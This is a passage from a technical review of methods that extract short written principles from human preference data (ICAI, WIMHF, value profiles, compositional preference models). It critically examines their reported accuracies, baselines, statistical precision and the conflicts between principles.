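ICAI's constitutions reproduced 92% of the test labels in the synthetic data, 71% in UltraFeedback and 61% in HH-RLHF. The datasets also differ in subject and size, so the fall from 92% to 61% doesn't isolate the effect of human labelling. Henneking and Beger note that the differences between replies in HH-RLHF are so subtle that people also struggle to guess which reply was preferred without seeing the label.

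They also compared an extracted constitution directly with the five planted principles. A language model matched up the two lists and rated their similarity from 1 to 10. ICAI's constitution scored 5.0, and an unrelated one about cats and dogs scored 2.2. But the planted constitution scored only 5.8 against itself, so although the ratings separate a related list from an unrelated one, they can't show how fully ICAI recovered the principles.

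### When the judge already agrees with the annotators

On the original AlpacaEval labels, GPT-4o reproduced 68% of the annotators' choices when given the constitution's five principles, and 73% as the default judge, with no principles. The 68% therefore does not show that the principles captured most of what the annotators wanted. Findeis and colleagues expected this result because they think the preferences in AlpacaEval are probably very close to those that developers had already trained the models on. They aimed here only to match the default judge while gaining a list that people can read and edit.

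Another of their comparisons shows that the 68% accuracy is weak evidence that the principles reflect the annotators' choices. They adapted a method called PopAlign, in which a language model writes its own principles for each pair and then judges the pair by them. The model never sees a human label, so its principles can't depend on these annotators' choices, yet PopAlign scored 69%. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, both methods scored 67% and the default judge scored 65%.

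Henneking and Beger tried the opposite control and gave the judge model an irrelevant constitution, adapted from the rules about cats and dogs.

| Dataset | Irrelevant constitution | ICAI constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 62.5% | 92.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 47.0% | 71.2% |
| HH-RLHF harmlessness | 56.6% | 60.7% |

On the human labels, ICAI's constitution scored only four points higher than a list of rules unrelated to the data. The unrelated list still did better than chance would explain on 500 pairs, even though the prompt told the model to judge only by the listed rules. Henneking and Beger saw a similar effect in the synthetic data and suspect that the model has difficulty choosing a harmful reply, whatever its instructions.

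The 24-point gap on UltraFeedback looks much better, but an irrelevant constitution is a weak baseline. A judge that must follow rules about cats will often have to guess when neither response mentions cats. A generic list of rules favouring accurate and clear answers might close most of the gap without using any labels from the dataset. Henneking and Beger don't report a default judge's score, which would help show how much of the 71% came from the extraction.

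Researchers can learn more from ordinary data by looking separately at the pairs on which the default judge disagrees with the annotators. In AlpacaEval these are about 27% of pairs, or some 18 in a test set of 65. The constitution has added something if it corrects many of those verdicts and spoils few of the others. Researchers need to report both groups, because a judge that flipped a coin would also correct half of the default judge's mistakes, but would get half of its correct verdicts wrong. They would also need many more pairs, since an accuracy of 50% measured on 18 pairs has a margin of error of about 23 points either way.

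### What reversed labels add

Reversing the labels removes the default judge's advantage. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed AlpacaEval labels without a constitution and 66% with one. Its verdict must have changed on at least 39% of the pairs, so the constitution must have affected its judgments. Agreement also improved in a larger experiment with 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing, from 34% for the default judge to 61% for the judge with a constitution.

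The score also depends on the judge model. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached only 39% with the same constitutions that GPT-4o had written, against 36% without them. Two models from Anthropic's Claude 3 family used one of these constitutions better than GPT-3.5-Turbo did but still fell short of GPT-4o. A low score can therefore mean that the principles are wrong or that the judge model fails to apply them.

The reversed test has a weakness. Swapping every verdict of the default judge gives 72%, compared with 66% for the five extracted principles, so the single instruction "choose the response you think is worse" would do better than the principles if the judge followed it reliably. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles that go against the model's usual preferences may bring out an "opposite persona", which then chooses the worse response even in pairs that none of the principles cover.

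Their experiment on duplicates fits the persona explanation. When the team stopped ICAI from merging similar principles, accuracy on the reversed AlpacaEval labels rose from 66% to 70%. Duplicates should waste space if the judge needs five separate considerations, but not if the constitution mainly has to override the judge's usual preferences. The difference is small, and the persona explanation is still a hypothesis. Even so, the result on reversed labels is better evidence that a constitution can change the overall direction of a judge's preferences than that each of its principles is right.

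An experiment with HH-RLHF avoids the problem without artificial labels. Findeis and colleagues extracted one set of constitutions from 100 pairs in which annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and another from 100 pairs in which they had chosen the less harmful one, then tested both sets on 1,000 new pairs of each kind. The two goals often conflict, because the fully harmless response to a dangerous request is to refuse. A judge with the matching constitution did better than the default judge on each dataset, and neither kind of constitution worked well on the other dataset. The harmlessness constitutions all included principles against promoting illegal actions, while the helpfulness ones often favoured a helpful tone and engagement with the user.

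Here the principles reflect a difference between two groups of human choices that no single default preference could produce. But the difference is large and comes from what the annotators were told to look for. Recovering the theme of those instructions is much easier than recovering why one annotator found a particular refusal too preachy.

### How precise a score on 65 pairs is

If a judge matches 66% of the labels in one test on 65 pairs, the usual 95% interval is

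$$0.66 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{65}} \approx 0.66 \pm 0.115.$$

The interval runs from about 54% to 78%. This is far above the default judge's 27%, so the main result on reversed labels holds. But the interval also includes the 72% from swapping verdicts. On the original labels, an interval of similar width around the constitution's 68% includes the scores of both the default judge and PopAlign, and the default judge leads the constitution by fewer than three pairs.

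The six runs probably shared most or all of their test pairs, so averaging over them reduces random error from the extraction but not from the choice of test pairs. The description of the experiment could mean that each run drew its own pairs, which would give 390 pairs and shrink the margin of error to about 4.7 points. But the default judge's results on reversed labels have a standard deviation of only 1.6 points across runs, and fresh samples of 65 pairs would produce about 5.5.

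Across the six runs on reversed labels, the constitution's score ranged from 54% to 72%. Most of this spread must come from differences between the constitutions rather than randomness in the judge, because when the team reused a single constitution four times with GPT-4o, the scores stayed between 69% and 71%. A single run of ICAI on these 65 pairs might therefore have produced a constitution that was barely better than guessing, or one that did as well as swapping every verdict.

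Larger test sets would settle some of the close comparisons. If two judges give different verdicts on 20% of pairs and their accuracies differ by four points, it takes about 480 test pairs for that difference to exceed the 95% margin. The experiment with 324 test pairs has a margin of 5.3 points for a single score, which is small enough to distinguish 61% from 34% but too large to rank constitutions that are nearly equally good.

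### Which steps of the algorithm matter

Findeis and colleagues also removed parts of ICAI one at a time. Replacing the testing and filtering steps with a random choice among the candidate principles did by far the most damage:

| Dataset | Full algorithm | Random choice of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, orthogonal | 87% | 52% |
| Synthetic, aligned | 92% | 69% |
| Synthetic, unaligned | 84% | 31% |
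| AlpacaEval, reversed labels | 66% | 41% |

On the aligned data, the default judge got every pair right without a constitution and did much worse with randomly selected candidate principles. Yet a language model had proposed each candidate to explain a choice it had been shown. A model can justify almost any chosen response, but the justification often doesn't help predict the choice in the next pair, which is a good reason to distrust explanations that nobody has tested on other pairs. Testing removes explanations that don't predict the labels, but it can't remove a false explanation that predicts them.

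The other steps had less consistent effects. When the team used a single neutral prompt to generate one principle per pair, accuracy fell from 84% to 63% on the unaligned synthetic data but barely changed on the reversed AlpacaEval labels. Keeping duplicates lowered accuracy on the orthogonal data from 87% to 80% and raised it on the aligned data from 92% to 94%. (The paper's discussion swaps these two results; the figures here follow its table.) With 30 pairs per dataset and standard deviations that often exceed eight points, most of these smaller differences could be due to chance.

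Filtering is also limited because ICAI tests each principle separately. Clifford and colleagues find that a principle's coverage and accuracy only partly predict how well the finished list will reproduce the labels.

### Finding better candidate principles

Testing can only choose among candidate principles, so several researchers have tried to improve the candidates. Kostolansky clustered embeddings of preference pairs from HH-RLHF before writing any principles. He hoped that each cluster would contain choices made for the same reason, so that the model could infer the reason from several examples at once. He also relabelled some of the pairs according to predefined principles to see whether the clusters would match those principles.

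Kostolansky concludes that his approach failed to extract a constitution because the pairs clustered by topic and not by preference. One would expect this from embeddings that mainly reflect what a text is about. Two pairs about cooking will be close together even if the annotator chose one response for its brevity and the other for its accuracy, while two choices made for brevity will be far apart if one concerns cooking and the other tax law. A model given the cooking cluster will find many similarities between the pairs, but very few that explain the choices.

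His thesis does check the principles against held-out samples, but Findeis and colleagues say this is not a reconstruction test like theirs. Because of their own results with duplicates, they doubt that more attention to clustering would produce more representative principles.

Henneking and Beger found a related fault in ICAI, which writes its principles from one pair at a time. One candidate in their trial runs was "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. The filter would normally discard such a principle, but ICAI draws at random from each cluster before filtering, and that draw may already have eliminated a more general principle about engaging with the user's interests.

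In their first improved version, they changed the prompt to ask for principles that generalise, and changed the algorithm to keep the principle closest to the centre of each cluster instead of a random one. The second change should prevent odd candidates from representing a whole group, but it also favours typical wording, so it may discard a principle with an important condition attached. Clifford and colleagues' variant does the opposite, prompting the model to make an inaccurate principle more specific by adding conditions or exceptions.

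Henneking and Beger's second version also changes what the discoverer model reads. For each pair, they subtract the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one:

$$d = e(y_w) - e(y_l).$$

Both responses to a question about hot sauce are about hot sauce, so subtracting one response's embedding from the other's should cancel much of the topic and leave what distinguishes the two. That addresses the problem Kostolansky ran into. The researchers compute these differences with three embedding models, one each for content, style and sentiment, and cluster the results. From the best clusters they select groups of three pairs and ask the model for principles that explain all three.

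In each of the top five groups from the synthetic data, at least two of the three pairs came from the same planted principle. With five equally common principles, a random group of three would meet that standard about half the time, and five random groups would all meet it about 3% of the time. The method therefore does seem to find related pairs, but a group in which one of the three pairs follows a different principle can still mislead the model that has to explain it.

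Accuracy improved clearly only on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had supplied the ratings and the researchers had kept only clear-cut cases. ICAI scored 71.2% there, the first improved version 73.8% and the second 76.2%. On the human labels from HH-RLHF, all three scored just under 61%, within 0.2 points of each other. On the synthetic data they scored 92%, 94% and 93%, but with 50 test pairs a two-point difference is a single pair. Higher accuracy on the synthetic data also didn't mean a closer match to the planted principles. The first improved version was the most accurate but left the similarity score at 5.0, while the second raised it to 5.4.

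A much simpler change helped the constitution as much as the three embedding models did. When Henneking and Beger showed the discoverer model the UltraFeedback ratings as well as the choices, the first version's accuracy rose from 73.8% to 76.8%. Ratings are more informative than choices alone because they record how much better one response was.

They also tested the constitutions on a model that writes responses. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, answered 100 UltraFeedback instructions with and without an extracted constitution in its prompt, and another model picked the better answers. Answers written with a constitution won 47% of the time, with a standard error of five points, whether the constitution came from UltraFeedback or from the unrelated synthetic data. The comparison mainly measures how well a model follows instructions, so it provides little evidence about the labels.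 Still, it provides no evidence that the UltraFeedback constitution contained anything useful and specific to UltraFeedback.

### Rationales from debating models

In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) argue that ICAI misses much of what goes into a complex judgement because it tries to explain each choice only once. In their method, several model personas debate each comparison, and the system derives its principles from their competing rationales. The final choices come either from a language model that reads the principles or from a decision tree, which applies a series of simple tests. They evaluate the method on preferences about creative work, using two benchmarks, MuCE-Pref and LiTBench.

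Kingslin and colleagues report that their method predicts better on average than other principle-based methods or prompting a model to deliberate. The benchmark site Wizwand lists accuracies for the method from 71% on long stories to 82% on experiment design. It doesn't list a default judge's score for comparison, so these figures are as hard to interpret as the 68% on AlpacaEval. Some of the gain could come from the decision tree, which can combine principles in ways that a flat list doesn't specify.

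The workshop abstract of *Democratic ICAI* makes the stronger claim that the debates uncover "deeper and more nuanced preference structure". That structure may not reflect the annotators' own reasons. Suppose a reader prefers one of two short stories. A persona playing a literary critic credits the restrained prose, an editor persona credits the pacing, and a teenager persona credits the twist at the end. The reader may have liked the twist, but she may also have disliked the other story's first line and skimmed the rest, which none of the personas would know.

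Information theory sets a limit on what the debate can add. Let $R$ be the annotator's reason, $D$ the recorded pair and label, and $E$ whatever explanation the models produce from $D$. The models have no other access to this annotator, so the data-processing inequality applies:

$$I(R;E) \le I(R;D).$$

$I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The personas' explanation can't contain more information about the annotator's reason than the pair and the label do, however many personas take part.

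A debate could still bring the constitution closer to her reason than ICAI does, because ICAI may leave much of the available information unused. If she liked the twist, a single explanation that mentions only vivid language is wrong, while a debate that produces ten explanations may include the right one. Some of the models' guesses may also be good because their training data includes a lot of writing about why people enjoy stories. Relying on that writing brings in the kind of outside assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable, and it helps only to the extent that these annotators resemble the people the writing describes.

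But a method still has to select the right explanation from the candidates. Selecting by how well each candidate predicts the labels can favour a feature that the judge model detects more easily over the twist, just as it can favour length over accuracy. With a larger pool, more candidates can also fit the labels by luck, although tests on new pairs would expose most of them.

Kingslin and colleagues also report that language models acting as annotators prefer the new constitutions. This is weak evidence about people, since a model may well favour the kind of explanation that models write. A more direct test would ask annotators to write their reasons, withhold them from the debating models, and check whether the debate comes closer to those reasons than a single explanation does. Bell and colleagues avoid guessing at this stage by deriving principles from reasons that people wrote themselves.

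## How much accuracy a short description gives up

Five principles can't capture everything in thousands of labels. If a richer model trained on the same labels predicts new ones much better than the principles do, the annotators' choices followed patterns that the principles leave out, and those patterns may include the reasons that mattered most to the annotators. The principles' accuracy alone doesn't show how much is missing, because that also depends on how high the accuracy could have been.

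### Stating the loss

The usual reference point is a black-box predictor, meaning a model whose criteria nobody can read, trained on the same labels. A reward model is the obvious choice. Subtracting the score of pure guessing from both results gives the share of above-chance accuracy that the short description retains:

$$R=\frac{A_{\text{short}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{black box}}-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

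Suppose a constitution reproduces 65% of new labels and a reward model reproduces 75%. Guessing would get half the labels right, so the constitution beats chance by 15 points and the reward model by 25, and $R$ is 15/25, or 60%. Dividing 65 by 75 gives 87%, which is higher because it includes the accuracy that guessing would achieve.

The black box may also miss patterns in the labels. Agreement between annotators helps set an upper limit on accuracy, because a predictor that doesn't know who did the labelling can't beat a coin flip on pairs where people split evenly. At the InstructGPT labelers' agreement rate of about 73%, a predictor that always knew the majority's choice would match between 73% and 84% of individual labels. The figure would be 84% if every pair divided people 84 to 16, and 73% if people were unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. A constitution that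 scored 66% on such data would have achieved between 47% and 70% of the possible gain over guessing.

Chance is a weak baseline, because the default judge often does much better. On AlpacaEval, the default judge even beat the constitution, so using its score as the baseline would make $R$ negative for any black box that beat the default judge. A high $R$ also doesn't prove that a constitution is faithful to the annotators' reasons, since the constitution and the reward model can both reflect the same bias.

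### How WIMHF describes a dataset

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares short descriptions of preference data with reward models trained on the same data. Its method, WIMHF, first finds how responses differ and uses the labels only at the end.

It starts by embedding each response as 1,536 numbers and subtracting one response's numbers from the other's:

$$e_\Delta = e(r_A)-e(r_B).$$

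Henneking and Beger always subtracted the rejected response from the chosen one, so their result already contained the label. Movva and colleagues avoided this by putting the two responses in random order.

A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that has to rebuild its input from only a few active features, then compresses the difference. Here it has 32 features, of which four on average are active for any one pair. To rebuild 1,536 numbers from about four, the network has to find ways in which responses regularly differ, such as one using emojis and the other not. The sign of a feature's value shows which response has more of that feature.

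At this point the features are only columns of numbers. To put them into words, the researchers give GPT-5 five pairs on which a feature has a very high value and ask what distinguishes the two responses. They repeat this with other samples until they have five candidate descriptions. A smaller model applies each candidate to 300 new pairs and marks which response fits it better, or that neither does. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's actual values. The researchers keep the best candidate for each feature, and drop the feature if that candidate's correlation is not statistically significant.

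Finally, a logistic regression relates each feature to the labels:

$$P(r_A \text{ preferred})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that turns reward differences into probabilities, $z_j$ is the feature's value, and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. Including length prevents a feature such as "uses lists" from getting credit merely because lists make responses longer. The researchers convert the result into a change in win rate. On Chatbot Arena, for example, headings, lists and bold type raise a response's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points.

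### What 32 features retain

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets. To measure how much accuracy was lost, they predicted the labels from the feature values and compared the AUC with that of a reward model fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B. On their largest dataset, an 8B model did no better than the 3B one. AUC is the probability that a model gives the first response a higher chance of winning in a random pair where the first response won than in a random pair where it lost, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

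The paper's abstract refers to all seven datasets, but its averages for this comparison match the five below. Community Alignment consists of conversations about values-related topics, and the Reddit data consists of comments compared by their upvotes. The last column gives $R$, calculated from the AUCs.

| Dataset | Reward model | Full embeddings | 32 features | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
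| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |

The mean of the last column is 67%, the figure Movva and colleagues report, but the values vary widely across datasets. On Chatbot Arena, 32 features predict votes almost as well as the reward model does, while on HH-RLHF they miss most of what the reward model has learned.

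Most of the loss comes from the embeddings and the simple regression, which can't represent everything that the reward model picks up. A regression on all 1,536 embedding values is unreadable and still retains only 77% of the reward model's gain on average. Compressing those values into 32 features lowers this to 67%, so compression accounts for less than a third of the total loss. Part of the problem may be that the embeddings cover the responses but not the prompt. On HH-RLHF, adding terms for how prompt and response interact raised the AUC of the embeddings from 0.647 to 0.674. This makes sense for a dataset about harmlessness, where whether a refusal is right can depend on the request.

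Adding more features of the same kind doesn't recover the lost accuracy. Movva and colleagues tried between 16 and 128 features and found that using more didn't improve AUC, even though going from 32 to 128 on Community Alignment raised the number of distinct, describable features from 24 to 72.

The comparison also favours short descriptions because the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. They note that correctness may largely determine the labels on these questions and that embeddings are unlikely to represent it. A short description would probably retain less accuracy on a dataset that included such questions.

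### From feature values to words

The 67% measures how much the feature values retain, but a reader gets only the descriptions. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features in each dataset have a description that correlates significantly with the feature. The mean correlation, or fidelity, is 0.33, and a description at that level accounts for about 11% of the variation in its feature. Some of the shortfall comes from the test, which compares a three-way mark with a continuous scale, and the average includes features that the researchers later drop. Still, someone predicting the labels from the written descriptions would very likely do worse than the regression, which uses the feature values. ICAI's accuracy scores aren't comparable with these AUCs, because they depend on a judge model reading the written principles.

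Movva and colleagues also compared the two methods, taking the ten strongest features from each on five datasets. After controlling for length, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of ICAI's 50. The test may favour WIMHF, since ICAI's features are represented in it by a language model's judgements on written principles. When both sets were included in one regression, 34 of WIMHF's features and 21 of ICAI's remained significant, so each method found something the other had missed.

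One serious omission from ICAI's ten principles is the strongest preference on Chatbot Arena, which is against responses that refuse a request. Refusing lowers a response's win rate by 31 points, and the refused requests are often for toxic content. Refusal is a feature of 16% of pairs, so ICAI's 10% cut-off shouldn't have excluded it. The preference also affects training. When the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, a reward model's accuracy rose from 9% to 46% on a safety benchmark where guessing would score 25%.

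Some evidence suggests that WIMHF's features overlap with annotators' reasons. Some Community Alignment annotators wrote explanations of their choices, which WIMHF doesn't use. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, a language model judged that the explanation matched at least one of the pair's four most active features. With four randomly chosen inactive features, the rate was 33.3%. A vague feature can easily match a brief explanation, as the second figure shows, but the 27-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

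### What the data can measure

WIMHF finds its features without using the annotators' labels, so it can show which preferences a dataset can be used to measure before anyone analyzes what the annotators preferred. Movva and colleagues call these features "measurable preferences" and the ones that predict the labels "expressed preferences."

Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction to start conversations about values. But PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to discuss topics such as abortion. Community Alignment's responses came from one model, which was asked for four responses expressing diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. A constitution extracted from PRISM could therefore lack a principle about luxury only because annotators rarely had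 the chance to express a view on it. Bell and colleagues raised the same problem for principles that models already follow. Researchers can use WIMHF to check for this problem before they pay for labels.

Even a preference that the labels do express can be misread. On Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points. General hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centre or left-leaning. The researchers read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's request. For example, one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response began by arguing that sustainability should come first.

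A principle such as "select the response that does not emphasise sustainability" would predict these labels well but badly misrepresent the annotators, who seem to have wanted an answer to the question. The principle lacks a condition about the prompt, which WIMHF can't supply because its features describe only the responses. A model trained on these labels might also learn to avoid sustainability when a user asks about it.

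### How many principles are enough

Clifford and colleagues found that adding principles beyond the first 20 to 30 improved accuracy only marginally, even with their refined principles. They tested this on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, letting a majority of the principle votes decide each label. They added principles one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved accuracy on the training pairs. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy fell after the first 20 to 30 because the later principles were worse and began to outvote the better ones.

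Adding weak principles to a good one can lower accuracy if all the principles get equal votes. Suppose one principle is right on 70% of pairs and two others are each right on 52%, with independent errors. A majority vote of the three is right only 62% of the time, because the two weak principles can outvote the good one, even though each is slightly better than chance. Weighting each vote by its reliability would avoid this loss, because the result would always follow the 70% principle.

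A larger pool of principles also makes it easier to fit noise. With ordinary ICAI principles, Clifford and colleagues' selection method reached 70.5% accuracy on the training pairs and 61.5% on new ones. Ranking principles by their individual scores reached 66.8% and 62.7%, so the more elaborate method did no better on new data.

They settled on 30 principles, six times as many as Findeis and colleagues used in their main experiments. A person can read 30 principles in a few minutes, but tracking how they interact is much harder. The curve applies only to majority voting, and a judge model reading the whole list might handle weak entries better or worse. The levelling-off also doesn't mean that 30 principles capture everything predictable, since WIMHF's AUC levelled off well below the reward model's on most datasets.

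### Summaries of one person's ratings

Another way to measure how much accuracy a short description loses is to summarise some of a person's choices and check how well the summary predicts her other choices. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) does this with value profiles, short texts describing the values that seem to lie behind someone's ratings. One language model, the encoder, reads some of a person's ratings and writes the profile. A second, the decoder, predicts her remaining ratings from the profile alone. The researchers trained versions of the decoder that received the original ratings, demographic details, or no information about the person, and tested all of them on people who weren't in the training data.

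They measured performance by log loss, $L$, a penalty that grows as the decoder gives a lower probability to the rating that the person actually chose. The share of information that survives in the profile is

$$\frac{L_{\text{nothing}}-L_{\text{profile}}}{L_{\text{nothing}}-L_{\text{examples}}}.$$

This has the same form as $R$, but it replaces chance with a decoder given people's average ratings. It therefore measures only what distinguishes one person from another. For example, if everyone dislikes rude answers, saying so in a profile doesn't raise its score.

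Profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved more than 70% of the usable information on all four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity in conversations and moral judgements. The first three concern individual people, but the "raters" in the moral judgements dataset were separate values, rights and duties. The decoder received nothing about each rater except the profile, so this figure measures how much information survives in words, which WIMHF's 67% does not. In a further check, a language model matched two profiles to the predictions they had produced. It was right in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset, although the researchers had picked profiles whose predictions differed most.

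Much shorter descriptions sometimes did nearly as well. The researchers replaced individual profiles with a few shared ones and assigned each person to the one that fitted best. Two profiles preserved 60% of the information in the toxicity data and 51% in the political opinions. For toxicity, the two profiles described a high tolerance for offensive language and a strong sensitivity to it. Eight profiles roughly matched individual ones on both datasets. On the other two datasets, shared profiles preserved at least 20% but were much less effective. A very short description seems to work where people differ mainly along one dimension, such as left and right in politics, and to fail where their differences are more varied.

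The result applies to constitutions only by analogy. Of the six datasets in the study, only PRISM contains choices between chatbot responses, and it was too small to give precise results. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that several sets of values may fit the same ratings, and the encoder may then pick one arbitrarily.

### Adding weights

Giving each entry a weight restores the priorities that a flat list leaves out. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, chose 13 features in advance, including factuality, readability and repetitiveness. They asked a language model to score each response on each feature and added length as a fourteenth. Logistic regression then found the weights $\lambda_c$ that best predict the labels:

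$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\sigma\left(\sum_c \lambda_c\,[r_c(y_1)-r_c(y_2)]\right)$$

$r_c(y)$ is response $y$'s score on feature $c$. A large weight on factuality and a small one on readability would show that factuality matters more.

Having only 14 weights makes the model less sensitive to the particular labels it was trained on. Go and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate sets of 10,000 labels, had one model pick the best of many responses, and checked whether the other agreed with its score. The weighted-feature models agreed much more closely than standard reward models did. They also had each kind of model, built on the same language model, choose from 16 candidate responses. On HH-RLHF, the weighted-feature model's choices beat a random candidate 74% of the time, compared with 59% for the standard model's. On a second dataset the figures were 58% and 56%, too close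 to show a difference. Claude 2 judged these comparisons, so they don't show what people would have preferred.

*Dataset Featurization* (2025) reports that automatically discovered features perform comparably to hand-chosen ones when the number of features is the same, and better when more discovered features are used.

When data is scarce, restricting a model to readable features may not reduce its accuracy. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model name ten dimensions along which films differ, such as emotional depth and humour, and another ten for moral dilemmas. In each study, about 450 people made 20 choices each. Models restricted to the named dimensions predicted a person's other choices at least as well as models using the ten directions that contain the most variation between options. After only 20 choices, a richer model can go wrong in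 many ways, and a good guess about what people care about helps rule them out.

Chatbot responses may be harder to describe this way. Fifteen named dimensions, including conciseness, structure and clarity, covered only 6.2% of the variation between responses, while ten dimensions covered about 15% for films and dilemmas. Much of the remaining variation may not affect people's choices, but Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't test predictions of human choices for chatbot responses.

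People can also like a summary for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In one version of the film study, participants could remove any inference about their tastes that they thought was wrong. They clearly preferred the resulting summaries to ones based on their choices alone, but the corrections didn't improve the predictions.

Weights are harder to interpret than a list. A feature's weight depends on which other features are in the model. Go and colleagues' 13 features include both "easy to understand" and "readability", and a regression can divide the credit between them almost arbitrarily, so a small weight doesn't show that annotators cared little about that feature. A model can also have too many features for anyone to read. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model whose score is exactly a weighted sum of features,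 and they report that it performs better than conventional reward models. With the larger of their two base models, it has about 65,000 features, up to 192 of which are active for one response. They call manual interpretation infeasible and have GPT-4o write the feature descriptions. A reader can look up why one response scored well, but can't read all the criteria the way she could read a constitution.

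### Adding exceptions

Weights can't represent a consideration that matters only in some situations. A positive weight on detail counts in favour of a long response even when the user has asked for one sentence. Many of the refined principles in Clifford and colleagues' variant of ICAI handle this with an exception, such as a preference for specifics "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". The sustainability principle would need the same kind of condition.

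The refined principles raised the accuracy of majority voting on new pairs from 60.7% to 64.6%. Part of that gain comes from discarding weak candidates early. The rewriting seems to help too, since in a separate comparison, principles that the model had rewritten did better than those that had passed the same filter without rewriting.

Some exceptions make a principle longer without adding much. One principle favours accurate, actionable instructions unless their correctness is the main concern, in which case accuracy should come first. Another favours concrete examples unless they are irrelevant, incorrect or unclear, which leaves the judge to decide almost everything. An exception this broad can also make a principle hard to refute, since any pair that contradicts it might fall under the exception. Longer principles may also be harder to apply consistently. The rate at which two models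 agreed on whether a principle applied to a pair fell from 82.8% to 80.9%, mostly because of the weakest model tested.

### Keeping some of the cases

The last option is to keep some of the annotators' decisions, either alongside the principles or instead of them. In Sorensen and colleagues' experiments, the original ratings were generally more informative than any summary of them. Examples can preserve exceptions and degrees of preference that nobody has put into words, and they contain no stated reasons that could be wrong.

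Examples leave the reader to guess why the annotator chose as she did. They also take longer to read than principles, and a collection of one person's decisions may reveal more about her than she would like.

Example cases are most useful where likely explanations of the annotators' choices conflict, such as when a short correct answer beat a long wrong one. Two or three such cases under each principle would show where the annotators stopped following it, and would lengthen a five-principle constitution by only a few pages.

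## Whether written principles settle a decision

A person or model has to apply a list of principles to choose between two responses. Clifford and colleagues therefore study the discoverer model, the judge model and the executor as separate parts of the process. If changing the judge model or executor changes the choices made with the same principles, reconstruction accuracy partly measures the judge and the executor, and the principles explain less of the annotators' behaviour than the score suggests.

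### When two principles conflict

A constitution could consist of two principles, "select the more concise response" and "select the more detailed response". Both can describe the same annotators, who may dislike padding but still want a full explanation. If a user asks why the sky is blue, and the choice is between a two-sentence answer and a detailed five-paragraph one, the principles conflict and the constitution provides no way to choose between them.

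Each principle can favour the first response, favour the second, or not apply, so two principles produce nine combinations. In six of these, at least one principle favours a response and neither opposes it, which settles the choice. In two, the principles conflict, and in one, neither applies. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call these cases consensus, conflict and indifference. With $n$ principles, $2(2^n-1)$ of the $3^n$ combinations are consensus. For five principles, that is only 62 of 243.

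Real pairs produce fewer conflicts than this count suggests, because many principles tend to favour the same response. Buyl and colleagues measured the conflict rate on two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. They took 21 principles from an Anthropic project that gathered public input for a constitution, and asked GPT-4o which response, if either, each principle favoured. The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs. Extracted constitutions may well conflict more often, because many of their principles concern style and apply to most pairs, and the judge model's prompt discourages it from answering that a principle doesn't apply.

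Even when the principles agreed on which response was better, human annotators chose the other one in 28.9% of cases on HH-RLHF and 14.4% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but they supplied the 21 principles after the labelling was done, and neither dataset comes with a full list of the principles behind its labels. The annotators may have had reasons that the 21 principles omit, or GPT-4o may have misapplied some of them.

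Conflicts do at least contain information about priorities. For any two principles $c$ and $c'$, researchers can count how often the annotators side with $c$ when the two disagree. Buyl and colleagues fit a weight $w$ to every principle so that

$$P(\text{annotator sides with } c \text{ over } c')=\sigma(w_c-w_{c'}),$$

which is how chess ratings predict the winner of a game. They also found that the priorities of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed markedly from those of the human annotators. If an extracted constitution leaves conflicts to a judge model, the model will probably resolve some of them differently from the people whose choices the constitution is supposed to describe.

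### Five executors

Clifford and colleagues compared five executors. One is the usual judge model, which reads the whole constitution and picks a response. The other four use only the principle votes:

- Majority vote picks the response that more principles favour. The program breaks ties in favour of whichever response comes first.
- Priority vote ranks the principles by their accuracy on the training pairs and follows the highest-ranked one that applies.
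- A decision tree checks one principle's vote at a time. Each result determines which principle it checks next, until it reaches a choice.
- LightGBM, a standard program for this kind of task, adds up the results of many small trees.

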